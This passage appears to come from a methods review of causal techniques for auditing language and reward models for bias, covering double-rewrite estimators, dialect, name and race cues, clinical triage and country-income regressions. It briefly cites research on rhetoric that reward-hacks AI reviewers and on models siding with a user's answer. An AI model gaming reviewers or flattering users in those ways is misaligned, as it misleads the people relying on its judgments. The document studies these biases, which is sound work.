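$$\tilde{\tau}_i = \begin{cases} R(x_i, y_i) - R(x_i, \text{Re}(y_i, 0)) & \text{if } w_i = 1 \\ R(x_i, \text{Re}(y_i, 1)) - R(x_i, y_i) & \text{if } w_i = 0 \end{cases}$$

This holds the topic and most of the content fixed, but one text in each pair has been through the rewriter and the other has not. The double-rewrite estimator sends the rewrite back through the rewriter to restore the original attribute, and compares the two rewritten texts:

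$$\hat{\tau}_i = \begin{cases} R(x_i, \text{Re}(\text{Re}(y_i, 0), 1)) - R(x_i, \text{Re}(y_i, 0)) & \text{if } w_i = 1 \\ R(x_i, \text{Re}(y_i, 1)) - R(x_i, \text{Re}(\text{Re}(y_i, 1), 0)) & \text{if } w_i = 0 \end{cases}$$

The full algorithm labels each response, rewrites it to the opposite value, rewrites the result back, scores both rewrites and subtracts. The original's score is never used. Averaging $\hat{\tau}_i$ over responses that started with the attribute estimates the average effect on the treated (ATT), and averaging over the others estimates the average effect on the untreated (ATU). The overall effect weights the two by their shares of the data:

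$$\widehat{\text{ATE}} = \frac{n_1}{n_0+n_1}\,\widehat{\text{ATT}} + \frac{n_0}{n_0+n_1}\,\widehat{\text{ATU}}$$

Suppose a text with typos and without the attribute scores 0, and the attribute truly adds 1.0 to the score. All the original texts contain typos, and 80% of the originals have the attribute. The first rewrite fixes the typos, which adds 0.3, and leaves none for the second rewrite to fix.

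| Starting text | Share | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Single-rewrite estimate | Double-rewrite estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the attribute | 80% | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7 | 1.3 − 0.3 = 1.0 |
| Lacks the attribute | 20% | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 1.3 − 0.0 = 1.3 | 1.3 − 0.3 = 1.0 |
| All texts | 100% | | | | 0.82 | 1.0 |

The single-rewrite errors have opposite signs in the two subgroups, so they would cancel if half the texts originally had the attribute. The cancellation also requires typos to be equally common in both subgroups, which an auditor can't assume.

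Reber and colleagues prove that the double-rewrite estimates are unbiased and that their error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, given two main assumptions. They divide a text into the target attribute $W$, features $Z$ that the rewriter leaves alone, such as topic and language, and features $\xi$ that it may change, such as spelling. The first assumption is that the reward is a sum in which $\xi$ has its own term:

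$$R = f(x, W, Z) + g(x, \xi)$$

The second is that each rewrite draws a new $\xi$ from the same distribution, which depends only on the rewriter, not on the original text or the direction of the attribute change. The term $g$ then has the same expected value in both rewritten texts, so the subtraction removes it.

### Tests with known answers

The first test measured the effect of starting a film review with a vowel, which should not affect its score. The researchers added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6, while its rewrite and the rewrite of that rewrite both scored −5.6. The single-rewrite estimate for that review was therefore −2.0, and the double-rewrite estimate was zero. As the share of misspelled words rose, the naive and single-rewrite averages became more negative, while the double-rewrite average stayed near zero.

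A second test measured how review length affects a sentiment classifier's output, an effect that should also be about zero. The researchers built eleven datasets of roughly 9,000 reviews each, raising the share of positive reviews that were long from 50% in the first to 100% in the last. In the last dataset, every positive review was long and every negative one short, so the naive comparison of long with short reviews measured sentiment. The naive estimate changed strongly as the correlation between length and sentiment increased. The single-rewrite estimate stayed fairly close to zero but drifted downward, and the double-rewrite estimate barely moved.

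For an attribute with a real effect, they used 5,148 responses that people had rated for helpfulness, and made helpfulness increasingly correlated with complexity. The naive estimate of the effect of helpfulness rose with the correlation. Both rewrite estimates stayed nearly constant, and the double-rewrite estimate varied less. Nobody knows the true effect, so this test can show that an estimate is stable but not that it is correct.

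On three open reward models, the naive method gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. NCSOFT built one of the three, OffsetBias, to remove biases in another, including a preference for long responses. RATE's estimates suggest that OffsetBias improved less on length than the naive estimates implied, and may now penalize complexity. Reber and colleagues conclude that the "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artifact of naive evaluation.

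Later work partly supports that conclusion but does not settle it. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used the double-rewrite procedure to test reward models and language models acting as judges on five attributes, with 100 queries per attribute. The models preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time and the version formatted as a list 89.5% of the time. A 60% preference is fairly weak, although random differences between the rewrites pull any such percentage toward 50%. RATE's theorem covers the average difference in score, not the share of pairs in which one version wins. The study also used only one order of rewriting, exaggerating the attribute and then reducing it, which corresponds to the ATU half of RATE.

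In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) give stronger evidence of a preference for length. They collected 1,000 pairs of real responses in which the one people rejected was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and at least as heavily formatted. Five reward models matched the human choice only 33% of the time on average. But the rejected responses may have had other qualities that raised their scores, and the pairs leave out every case in which people preferred the longer response. The result shows that reward models often misjudge such pairs, but it does not isolate the effect of length.

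### When the side effects do not cancel

Let $\delta_1$ be the average side effect on the score when the rewriter adds the attribute and $\delta_0$ the average side effect when it removes it. If the two differ, both halves of RATE estimate

$$\tau + \delta_1 - \delta_0$$

instead of the true effect $\tau$, and a larger sample only makes the wrong answer more precise. Making a text longer is an example, since a rewriter has to fill the extra space with something. In an illustration from Bharadwaj and colleagues, the short response reads "Regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles, and reduces stress." The long version brings in jogging, a daily minimum of 30 minutes and cortisol levels. A reward model that prefers it may be responding to the detail or the jargon.

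Dialect is a plausible case too. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) notes that in one dataset of paired tweets, crowdworkers translated African American English into Standard American English under instructions that also led to changes in word choice and formality. All six models that *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested favored Standard American English, even when the user was writing in African American English. A model with that preference might fully convert a text into Standard American English but only partly convert one into African American English.

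Suppose a model's scores don't depend on dialect but are 0.3 higher for formal text. If every rewrite into Standard American English makes the text formal and every rewrite into African American English makes it casual, RATE will estimate a dialect effect of −0.3 in both subgroups. The tests with induced correlations would not reveal this error, because it stays the same however the attributes are correlated in the data. Only a case with a known answer, like the vowel test, could reveal it. Human review can catch some side effects. For *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, a native speaker checked all 546 translated passages for meaning, naturalness and stereotyped additions. But a translation can pass all three checks and still be less formal than the original.

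Side effects can also accumulate. If the second rewrite in the worked example added another 0.3, perhaps by polishing the style further, the double-rewrite estimates would be 1.3 for texts that started with the attribute and 0.7 for the rest, or 1.18 overall. This error is as large as the single-rewrite error but has the opposite sign. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) avoided this problem by rewriting each research paper in two opposite rhetorical directions, both times from the same original, and comparing the scores that AI reviewers gave the two versions. Each version went through the rewriter once, so no second round of polish distorts the comparison. However, some rewrites push a text further in a direction it already leans, which may exaggerate the attribute. The design also doesn't remove the difference $\delta_1 - \delta_0$.

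Liu and colleagues go further in separating attributes from side effects. They train a small network on a reward model's internal representations, with one dimension for each attribute and an extra one for changes common to different kinds of rewrite. For verbosity and for emojis, they also subtract the effect of a matched control rewrite. These corrections remove the general effects of rewriting, but would not remove a side effect that appears only when the rewriter changes one particular attribute. For example, changing a text's dialect might also change its formality.

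The additivity assumption can fail even if the rewriter treats both directions alike. For example, a model might mark down a dialect by one point when the text contains typos but not when the spelling is clean. RATE scores only rewritten texts, which have clean spelling, so it would report no effect even though the model would penalize many real users who make typos. That result is correct for tidy, slightly formal texts like those GPT-4o produces. If the estimand concerns the texts people actually send, the auditor should also score some originals or tell the rewriter to keep the errors.

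One safeguard is to inspect the rewrites. Reber and colleagues did this by eye and found that a request for negative sentiment could turn a neutral question about folding clothes into one about making them "annoyingly the same size". *RewardExplainer* (2026) used two language models to score rewrites from 1 to 10 on whether they changed the target attribute and preserved the rest. An auditor can compare such scores for adding and removing the attribute to see whether one direction works less well.

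But model judges can overlook changes that matter. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026) tested four judges on altered statements, and they wrongly approved the same alteration 23 to 60 percentage points more often when it was part of a broader rewrite. DeepSeek rejected a change from "often" to "always" when it was the only edit, but approved it and called it minor when the sentence had other edits too. Giving the judges a checklist cut wrong approvals by 24 to 76 points, though one judge still approved 19 of 80 altered passages.

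Sometimes a template makes rewriting unnecessary. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether reward models favor agreement with the user by giving them a user's suggested answer and two replies of the form "The answer is …" that differed only in the answer. The models switched to the user's answer on 12% to 87% of the questions they otherwise got right, depending on the model and the question set. Because the replies came from a template, a rewriter could not have caused this effect. Templates this short can rarely capture differences in dialect or tone.

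### Bounding the remaining bias

If the side effects can't be eliminated, the auditor can ask how large they would have to be to overturn the result. Harmless edits, such as the matched paraphrases that Yang and colleagues used, give a rough idea of how far a score moves when the wording changes. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, derive a bound instead. Their estimand, the isolated effect, is the effect of the attribute when the rest of the text, $a^c$, has the same distribution $P^*$ with and without it:

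$$\tau^* = E_{a^c \sim P^*}[\,Y(1, a^c) - Y(0, a^c)\,]$$

The rest of a text is too complex to measure completely, so the researcher summarizes it. The summary can be counts of certain kinds of words, for example, or an embedding, which is a list of numbers that a language model computes from the text. One model predicts the outcome from the attribute and this summary. Another predicts from the summary whether the text has the attribute, and the researcher uses its predictions to weight each text. The estimate that combines the two models is correct if either model is correct.

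Whatever the summary leaves out can bias the estimate $\hat{\tau}$, but only up to a limit:

$$|\hat{\tau} - \tau^*| \le \sigma\,\nu\,C_Y\,C_D$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the average squared error in predicting the outcome, and $\nu^2$ is the average squared weight. Weights become large when overlap is poor. If only 1% of texts with a certain summary have the attribute, each text that has it gets a weight of 100. The researcher chooses $C_Y$ and $C_D$, which express how much the omitted features could add to the two models. Dividing $|\hat{\tau}|$ by $\sigma\nu$ gives the robustness value, the largest product $C_Y C_D$ at which the omitted features cannot reverse the sign of the estimate. For example, if the estimate is 0.5, $\sigma = 1$ and $\nu = 2$, the robustness value is 0.25.

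A more detailed summary usually lowers $\sigma$ and raises $\nu$, so adding detail can make the bound better or worse. In product reviews with simulated outcomes, Lin and colleagues increased the number of word categories in the summary from two to nine. The estimates moved closer to the known effect and the robustness values rose. They also estimated the effects of two weight-loss drugs from Reddit posts and compared the results with a clinical trial. Most summaries gave an effect in the right direction, but every confidence interval included both zero and the trial's result.

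For one of its better summaries, the drug study tried to find realistic values of $C_Y$ and $C_D$ by deliberately removing information from the posts. Even with drug names, body weights and words such as "gain" and "loss" masked, the lower bound on the estimate stayed above zero. That bound accounts for omitted information but not sampling error, which was large here. An auditor could apply the same approach to rewritten texts by including measured side effects such as length, typos and formality in the summary, then removing one to see how much an unmeasured side effect of similar strength might matter.

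A very detailed summary of a text, such as a good embedding, also records the attribute itself. A classifier can then tell exactly which texts have the attribute, so those texts have no comparable texts without it. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, faced this problem with texts they had generated by changing a feature inside a language model. They removed the part of each embedding that carries the attribute, adjusted for the rest, and derived a bound on the remaining error. In simulations, this came closer to the true effects than adjusting for full embeddings did. But if a rewriter makes texts formal whenever it writes Standard American English, removing dialect from the embedding also removes formality. The auditor then needs some texts in which dialect and formality vary separately.

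## What names, dialects and labels convey besides the group

An auditor can swap "Greg" for "Jamal" by changing one word, without a rewriter, so there is little risk of unintended changes to the rest of the text. But a name often conveys more than group membership, and the model may also infer income or schooling from it.

### Information equivalence

Dafoe and colleagues call the condition that would rule this out information equivalence. A cue meets the condition if it changes what the reader believes about the group and leaves the reader's other relevant beliefs alone. Write $Z$ for the version of the cue and $B_i(Z)$ for what reader $i$ then believes about background features such as income:

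$$B_i(Z=1) = B_i(Z=0) \quad \text{for every } i$$

When this fails, the effect of the cue can differ from the effect of believed group membership in size or even in sign. For a language model, $B$ can stand for whatever the model infers from the cue, whether or not "belief" is the right word.

Dafoe and colleagues predict which beliefs a cue will change by assuming that readers know roughly which features go together in the world and update accordingly. Models trained on human writing probably learn many of the same associations, along with false stereotypes. A placebo test checks the prediction by asking about features that the cue should not change. In Dafoe and colleagues' democracy experiment, with 3,080 American respondents, the label changed beliefs about all ten background features tested, including the religion and race of the country's population.

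An auditor can run a placebo test by prompting the model separately to estimate the applicant's income under each name. The estimates show what the model can infer when asked, which may differ from what it uses when deciding.

### Names and social class

Human readers infer social class as well as race from names. Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022), in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, collected 151,899 impressions of 1,000 full names from 11,530 people in the United States. The first three surveys, with 1,004, 2,002 and 1,035 respondents, asked what education and income a person with each name probably had. Respondents rated White and Asian names highest on both, followed by Black names and then Hispanic names.

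Those surveys asked about race first, which might have influenced the later answers. But the fourth survey, with 5,631 respondents, asked only about social class and found a similar order. On average, respondents placed White names between middle and upper class, Black names between middle class and lower or working class, and Hispanic names slightly below Black names.

The fifth survey matters most for audits because, like most résumés, it stated a degree. Its 1,858 respondents read that a named person had a high school degree or a bachelor's degree from either a state school or an Ivy League school. With a high school or state school degree, they still placed people with Black names in a lower class than people with White names. The Ivy League degree shrank this gap considerably, but it remained statistically significant. A résumé audit that finds a gap between Black and White names may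 therefore be picking up class as well as race. However, the surveys prompted respondents to think about class, and a hiring manager skimming résumés may not think about it.

### Four cues for the same group

If each cue conveys something different besides the group, audits that use different cues could reach different conclusions about the same model. Tonneau and colleagues tested this with 14.8 million prompts in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*. They used questions people might ask a chatbot: whether a symptom needs a doctor, what starting salary to request, and whether an employer or landlord is breaking the law. They chose cases where the right answer doesn't depend on the user's race or gender.

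The study signalled race to Llama-3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2 in four ways. It gave a first name in a note such as "User name is Tyrone", put an explicit racial label in the same kind of note, placed an earlier conversation with a real Black or White user before the question, or translated the question into African American English.

For each question, the researchers subtracted the answer without a cue from the answer with one, then correlated these shifts across questions. The average correlation between different cue types for the same group was about 0.66, compared with about 0.98 between Black and White versions of the same cue type. Three lists of names correlated with one another at 0.99, and names correlated with explicit labels at 0.84. Dialect correlated least with the other cues, at 0.49.

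The models may still respond to race despite the 0.98 correlation. Notes about "Tyrone" and "Brad" share a format, which alone can move an answer. Both shifts are also measured from the same no-cue answer, so any noise in that answer raises the correlation. Noise may partly explain dialect's low figure too, because each question had only one translation, while each list supplied 100 Black names to average over. Even so, the form of the cue clearly moved the answers more than the group did.

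The disparities also differed between cues. The researchers calculated a ratio of Black to White outcomes for every cue in each of the nine combinations of model and task. In eight of the nine, at least two cues showed disparities in opposite directions, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. The researchers also compared the conclusion from each cue with the majority conclusion for that model and task. For race, 23 of 71 differed from the majority (32.4%), and for gender, 14 of 62 did (22.6%).

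Tonneau and colleagues say that an audit with one cue would misstate the direction of the difference in a quarter to a third of cases. That is a little too strong, because a cue that found no difference could also count as disagreeing with the majority. The three name lists also count as separate cues, which pulls the majority toward the results for names. Most of the differences were small. All the racial ratios were between 0.92 and 1.08, and with this many prompts even a 1% difference can be statistically significant.

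### Why the cues disagree

The researchers examined two explanations. The first is that some cues barely signal race to the models. To test this, they gave each model the same prompts and asked it to guess whether the user was "Black", "White" or "unknown". The table gives the share of prompts with a Black cue for which the model guessed "Black".

| Cue | Llama-3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
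| Explicit label | 99.4% | 65.1% | 99.3% |
| African American English | 14.5% | 0% | 9.7% |
| First name (three lists) | 4.7–11.2% | 0% | 8.6–35.6% |
| Earlier conversation (two datasets) | 0.1–1.7% | 0% | 0.2% |

Names produced little or no racial disparity in most comparisons. The table suggests this is partly because a first name in a memory note is a much weaker signal of race than the full names, pronouns and titles in Gaebler and colleagues' applications. Models usually inferred the intended race from those applications.

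The second explanation is that cues also change other features of the prompt's language. Adding an earlier conversation lengthened the average prompt from 42 words to 182 or 288, depending on the dataset, made its tone more positive, and raised its reading level by about five school grades. African American English lowered the reading level by about two thirds of a grade, but the reading-level formula assumes standard English, so it may understate the dialect's complexity.

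OLMo 2 provides the best evidence that these changes affect the output by themselves. When asked directly, it never identified a user writing in African American English as Black, yet it recommended salaries about 8% lower when prompted in that dialect. The model may have responded to the wording without inferring race, although its answer to a direct question may not reveal every association it uses.

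The study also ran regressions that predicted each answer from the race the model guessed, the race the cue was meant to signal, and the reading level. Reading level was significant for all nine combinations of model and task, and guessed race for seven. For example, GPT-5.2 recommended $1,239 more when it guessed that the user was Black rather than White, and $254 less for each additional grade of reading level. Statistical significance is weaker evidence than it looks here, because some of the regressions had around five million observations, enough for even very small effects to be significant. When the researchers added controls for length, sentiment, politeness and syntax, guessed race was significant in only four of the nine. The study also didn't randomize the guesses, so the prompts that led a model to guess "Black" may have differed in other ways.

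### Dialect with the meaning held fixed

Dialect agreed least with the other cues, and it is also the cue that researchers have worked hardest to separate from its companions. People who write in different dialects often write about different things, so a simple comparison of their posts mixes dialect with topic. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, dealt with this by using 2,019 tweets in African American English together with translations into Standard American English. They put each version into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and compared the probabilities of the next word. If $t_i^A$ and $t_i^S$ are the two versions of tweet $i$ and $v$ is the prompt, the association between an adjective $x$ and the dialect is

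$$q(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(x \mid v(t_i^A))}{P(x \mid v(t_i^S))}$$

A positive score means that the model links the adjective more strongly with African American English. The same method works for jobs and verdicts.

Matching texts for meaning rules out topic as an explanation, but the models might still penalize any dialect or any departure from standard spelling. Hofmann and colleagues tested other dialects, including Appalachian English, as well as deliberately noisy text. Neither explanation adequately accounted for the stereotypes. They also tested single features of African American English, such as "finna" for the near future or leaving out "is". Each feature evoked the stereotypes by itself, and texts with more of these features evoked them more strongly.

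The study covered 12 versions of five older models: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In hypothetical trials where the defendant's words were the only evidence, the models convicted in 68.7% of cases with African American English and 62.1% with Standard American English. For defendants guilty of first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with Standard American English. These rates combine the translated pairs with a second set of tweets that differed in meaning, though the two sets gave consistent results overall.

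When asked about African Americans directly, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive adjectives, but they produced only negative ones for speakers of the dialect. Training with human feedback, in which people's ratings shape a model's responses, seems to have contributed to this gap. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average favorability of the adjectives for African Americans was 0.22 in GPT-3, which had no such training, and 1.05 in GPT-3.5. For speakers of the dialect, it barely changed, from −1.15 to −1.03. An audit that used only explicit labels would have missed the negative associations with the dialect.

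Even with the controls, the cue conveys more than race. A tweet in African American English may also suggest something about its writer's schooling, region or age, and the standard versions, which crowdworkers wrote, may be more formal. The experiments provide strong evidence that the models penalized this dialect in particular, but weaker evidence that they did so only by inferring the writer's race.

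Later models show the same bias. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) reports that all 19 models it covers, from nine organizations, rated texts in African American English as less professional in tone (by 0.774 on average) and their writers as less educated (by 0.688). The gaps were smaller for hireability (0.305, significant in 14 models) and intelligence (0.179, significant in 11). The largest effects were on the ratings closest to style and schooling, as we would expect from a cue that conveys more than race. The pattern was less uniform when names signalled race.

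Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model rate 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits. Each pair had a dialect version and a standard version of the same tweet. When the models rated each tweet separately, the standard version scored higher on articulation by 0.59 to 0.69 standard deviations of the paired differences. Showing both versions together widened most gaps, and DeepSeek's average effect grew by about 52%. The increase may be smaller when a model compares real candidates, because the paired tweets differ in little except dialect and give the model almost no other basis for different ratings.

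Kondapally and colleagues also told the models which dialect each tweet was in. They report that this often made the bias worse, contrary to what Hofmann and colleagues found. But the increase appeared mainly in side-by-side comparisons, and when tweets were rated separately, the label reduced the bias for Llama and DeepSeek. Both results could be right, because Kondapally and colleagues labeled the tweets as African American English, while Hofmann and colleagues asked the models about African Americans.

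### Several cues and many names

The most direct remedy is to use several cues and report each result separately. Tonneau and colleagues recommend giving the range across cues instead of one pooled figure, and checking beforehand how strongly each cue signals the group and what else it changes. This requires more prompts and may leave the auditor without a single answer. There is also a trade-off between isolating the group and keeping prompts realistic. An explicit label changes little else, but few people state their race before asking about their symptoms. Dialect is more realistic because people do write in it, but it changes the whole request.

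For names, an auditor can use many per group and adjust for the social class that each one suggests. Let $Y_{ij}$ be the output for text $i$ with name $j$. Let $G_j$ be 1 for a Black name and 0 for a White one, and let $S_j$ be the name's rated class:

$$Y_{ij} = \alpha_i + \beta G_j + \gamma S_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $\alpha_i$ accounts for the strength of each application, and $\beta$ is the remaining gap between Black and White names of the same rated class. Suppose a model responds only to class, approving 10 percentage points more often for each step up, and Black names are rated half a step lower on average. The raw gap is 5 points, but class explains all of it, so $\beta$ should be zero.

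It will do so only if the ratings are accurate. If half the variation in ratings within each group is noise, the regression will estimate $\gamma$ as 5 instead of 10 and leave a spurious racial gap of 2.5 points. Human ratings may also be the wrong ones to use. *AgentFairBench* found that models differ widely in how readily they take Black-coded names as lower-status, so one set of human ratings can't fit them all. The auditor could instead ask the audited model for ratings, though the model may not use them when producing the outputs being audited.

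Crabtree and colleagues found that respondents placed a few White names below the middle class and a few Black names above it, but the two distributions of perceived class mostly did not overlap. Comparing Black and White names at equal perceived class therefore depends on names whose perceived class is atypical for their group, and these may also be rarer in the training data. The comparison also assumes that perceived race does not itself lower perceived class. If it does, adjusting for class removes part of the effect of race.

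### Crossing the cue with a stated feature

The auditor can state in the prompt a feature that a name suggests, and vary it independently of the group cue, instead of adjusting for it. Dafoe and colleagues tried this in a survey about welfare applicants with names such as Emily and Latoya. One version also said whether the applicant's quality as a worker was poor or excellent. This reduced the differences between names in what respondents assumed about work history and criminal convictions. Respondents still made different assumptions about whether the applicant grew up poor and would soon have another child.

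An audit of emergency triage shows how much such stated features can affect a model's answers. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate the urgency of children's emergency visits from 352 records. They then added one line to each record, such as the patient's race or insurance, and asked again. The instructions told the models to ignore such information. The table shows how often the added line changed Qwen2.5-7B's rating. The model gave identical answers when the researchers repeated a prompt, so random variation does not explain the changes.

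| Added line | Less urgent | More urgent | Net share made less urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 8.8% | 7.1% | 1.7% |
| Non-Hispanic Black | 10.5% | 8.5% | 2.0% |
| Commercial insurance | 18.5% | 1.4% | 17.0% |
| Uninsured | 14.5% | 5.1% | 9.4% |
| High-income neighborhood | 14.5% | 1.7% | 12.8% |
| Low-income area | 3.1% | 8.5% | −5.4% |
| Stable housing | 18.2% | 0.6% | 17.6% |
| Unstable housing or homelessness | 2.6% | 15.6% | −13.1% |

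Adding "Non-Hispanic Black" to the records changed 19.0% of the ratings and adding "White" changed 15.9%, so most of the changes probably come from adding any line about race. On net, "White" made the rating less urgent for 6 of the 352 children and "Non-Hispanic Black" for 7. A test for racial bias should therefore compare the two labels with each other, rather than either one with the original record.

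Income and housing had much larger effects. Changing housing from stable to unstable shifted the net figure by about 31 percentage points, and changing the area from high-income to low-income shifted it by 18. A name that suggests poverty could therefore raise this model's urgency ratings more than the word "Black" changes them.

Aljohani and colleagues added only one attribute at a time, so their audit can't show whether race matters more for uninsured patients than for insured ones. For that, the auditor needs all four combinations of race and insurance for each record. If $Y$ is the urgency rating, the quantity of interest is

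$$[\,Y(\text{Black, uninsured}) - Y(\text{White, uninsured})\,] - [\,Y(\text{Black, insured}) - Y(\text{White, insured})\,]$$

Each bracket is a controlled direct effect of race at one level of insurance. The difference between the two brackets is noisier than their average, and if their errors are independent, estimating the difference as precisely as the average takes about four times as many records.

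The number of combinations also grows quickly with the number of attributes. The triage audit had five racial categories and 17 other attributes with two values each. Varying one attribute at a time takes 39 prompts per record, while crossing them all would take 655,360. A common compromise is to draw combinations at random, which gives the average effect of each attribute but little information about any particular combination.

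Stating more features has other drawbacks. Some combinations are implausible, such as a homeless patient with a high-income address, and a model may respond to the implausibility. Dafoe and colleagues also warn that a stated detail can make a cue more informative about something else. If a scenario is set in the Middle East, describing the country as a democracy is stronger evidence about its religion than it would be elsewhere.

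Where possible, they prefer a design they call an embedded natural experiment. The text presents the feature of interest as the result of chance, so readers have no reason to infer anything else from it. In one example, a lottery decides which employees receive free childcare, so an employee's place is not evidence of how family-friendly the firm is. For a country cue, a form could say that a resettlement lottery sent the applicant to A instead of B. The applicant's schooling before the move should then look the same for either country, although their current income might not. Even with this design, some beliefs about the firm still differed in the childcare survey, perhaps because people who read that they had won assumed there were more places. No comparable story is available for race, because race is not assigned by lottery.

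### If race is itself a bundle

These remedies treat class, schooling and neighborhood as confounders. Maya Sen and Omar Wasow, in *Race as a Bundle of Sticks* (2016), argue that race is made up of such elements, including dialect, religion and social status. If an auditor removes them one by one, it is unclear what the remaining "effect of race" means. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann goes further in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019). She argues that race consists of social meanings and positions, so the idea of changing someone's race while keeping everything else the same is incoherent and misdescribes discrimination.

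The objection is strongest against findings of no disparity. Suppose an auditor matches Black and White names on class and finds that a hiring model treats them equally. The vendor may advertise this as proof of fairness even though applicants named Lakisha still get fewer interviews, because the model penalizes the class their names suggest. Hofmann and colleagues similarly kept the tweets with unmatched meanings because real applicants' posts differ in content, and removing those differences could understate the harm.

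Auditors can reply that they need to measure only the effect of a particular cue, not of race as such. They can randomly assign a cue such as the name at the top of a résumé. Sen and Wasow themselves recommend studying exposure to racial cues. Dafoe and colleagues suggest also stating possible mediators, such as class, in the text to see how much of the cue's effect remains. An auditor can then report both the full effect of the name, which is what applicants experience, and the effect that remains when class is fixed, which helps developers find the cause.

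This reply is valid, but it limits the conclusion to the cue under test. An auditor can't infer the effect of a dialect from the effect of a name, or calculate the overall disparity between Black and White users without also knowing how often members of each group display the cue. For example, OLMo 2 recommended salaries about 8% lower for prompts written in African American English. If 30% of Black users and 2% of White users wrote to it in that dialect, and nothing else differed, the average gap between the groups would be about 2.2%.

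## Regressing country-level differences on income, conflict and news coverage

Country names also combine several cues. "Ethiopia" and "Norway" differ in income, in recent wars and in how often they appear in English-language newspapers, and a model may respond to any of these. To find out which, researchers usually run the same prompt with many different country names and regress the model's outputs on outside data about each country.

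### The part of the experiment that is not random

If $\bar{Y}_c$ is the average output when the prompt names country $c$, the regression is

$$\bar{Y}_c = \alpha + \beta_1\,\text{Income}_c + \beta_2\,\text{Conflict}_c + \beta_3\,\text{Coverage}_c + \varepsilon_c$$

The coefficient $\beta_1$ is the expected difference in output between two countries that are one unit apart in income but have the same levels of conflict and news coverage. The World Bank publishes national income figures. ACLED, a database of political violence and protest, supplies counts of conflict events, and GDELT, an index of online news, supplies counts of articles.

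The auditor decides which country each prompt names, so comparing "Ethiopia" with "Norway" is a true experiment. But the auditor can't assign Ethiopia a different income, and countries with different incomes also tend to differ in their wars, languages, universities and press coverage. The regression therefore compares countries that differ in many ways at once, as any cross-country study in economics does. Running every prompt another hundred times makes $\bar{Y}_c$ more precise but does not solve this problem.

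*How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) describes the same difficulty for texts. Researchers can usually randomize only whole texts, but they want to know the effects of particular features of those texts, so they need an extra assumption. Here the assumption is that the regression includes every feature that is correlated with income and affects the output. A related problem arises when researchers randomize a treatment and ask whether its effect depends on something they did not randomize. According to *A Generalized Framework for the Estimation of Causal Moderation Effects* (Bansak, 2017), conventional methods do not give unbiased answers to that question. If an auditor found that replacing a Northern country with a Southern one changes the output more when the Southern country is poor, that would not establish that poverty is the reason.

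### Choosing between academics from richer and poorer countries

AlDahoul and colleagues used this method in their gatekeeping study, in which five models played a professor who had received requests for a paywalled article, an unpublished dataset or a CV. In a pilot with one requester at a time, every model approved every request, so there were no differences to analyze. The main study therefore presented two requesters and allowed the professor to help only one. Both had the same academic rank, but one came from one of 32 countries in the Global North and the other from one of 80 in the Global South. The researchers ran every pair in both orders, for three resources and four ranks, which took 307,200 prompts.

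Llama 3.1 8B picked the first-listed requester 75% of the time, so running both orders was essential. Averaged over both orders, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly chose the Southern requester, while two small models, Gemma 3n E2B and Llama 3.1 8B, mostly chose the Northern one.

The researchers then attached each country's 2023 GDP per person, which was available for 75 of the Southern countries and all the Northern ones. With $P$ as the probability of choosing the Southern requester, they fitted a logistic regression for each model:

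$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \gamma_0 + \gamma_1\log_{10}\text{GDP}_S + \gamma_2\log_{10}\text{GDP}_N + \gamma_3\,\text{Order}$$

Because the logarithms are to base 10, $e^{\gamma_1}$ is the factor by which the odds change when the Southern country is ten times richer. A second version replaces the two incomes with their ratio:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \theta_0 + \theta_1\log_{10}\frac{\text{GDP}_S}{\text{GDP}_N} + \theta_2\,\text{Order}$$

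The log ratio is zero when the two countries are equally rich. With order coded as +0.5 or −0.5, the intercept $\theta_0$ therefore gives the preference at equal income, or $1/(1+e^{-\theta_0})$ as a probability. A probability above 0.5 would mean that the model favors Southern requesters for some reason other than relative income.

| Model | Chose the Southern requester | Odds ratio if the Southern country is 10 times richer | Odds ratio if the Northern country is 10 times richer | Probability of choosing South at equal income (95% interval) |
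|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 74.8% | 0.11 | 5.93 | 0.35 (0.23–0.49) |
| Gemini | 86.8% | 0.10 | 4.35 | 0.60 (0.50–0.70) |
| Claude | 80.5% | 0.11 | 7.10 | 0.48 (0.36–0.59) |
| Gemma | 14.9% | 1.43 | 3.19 | 0.11 (0.06–0.19) |
| Llama | 30.2% | 0.67 | 3.16 | 0.13 (0.08–0.20) |

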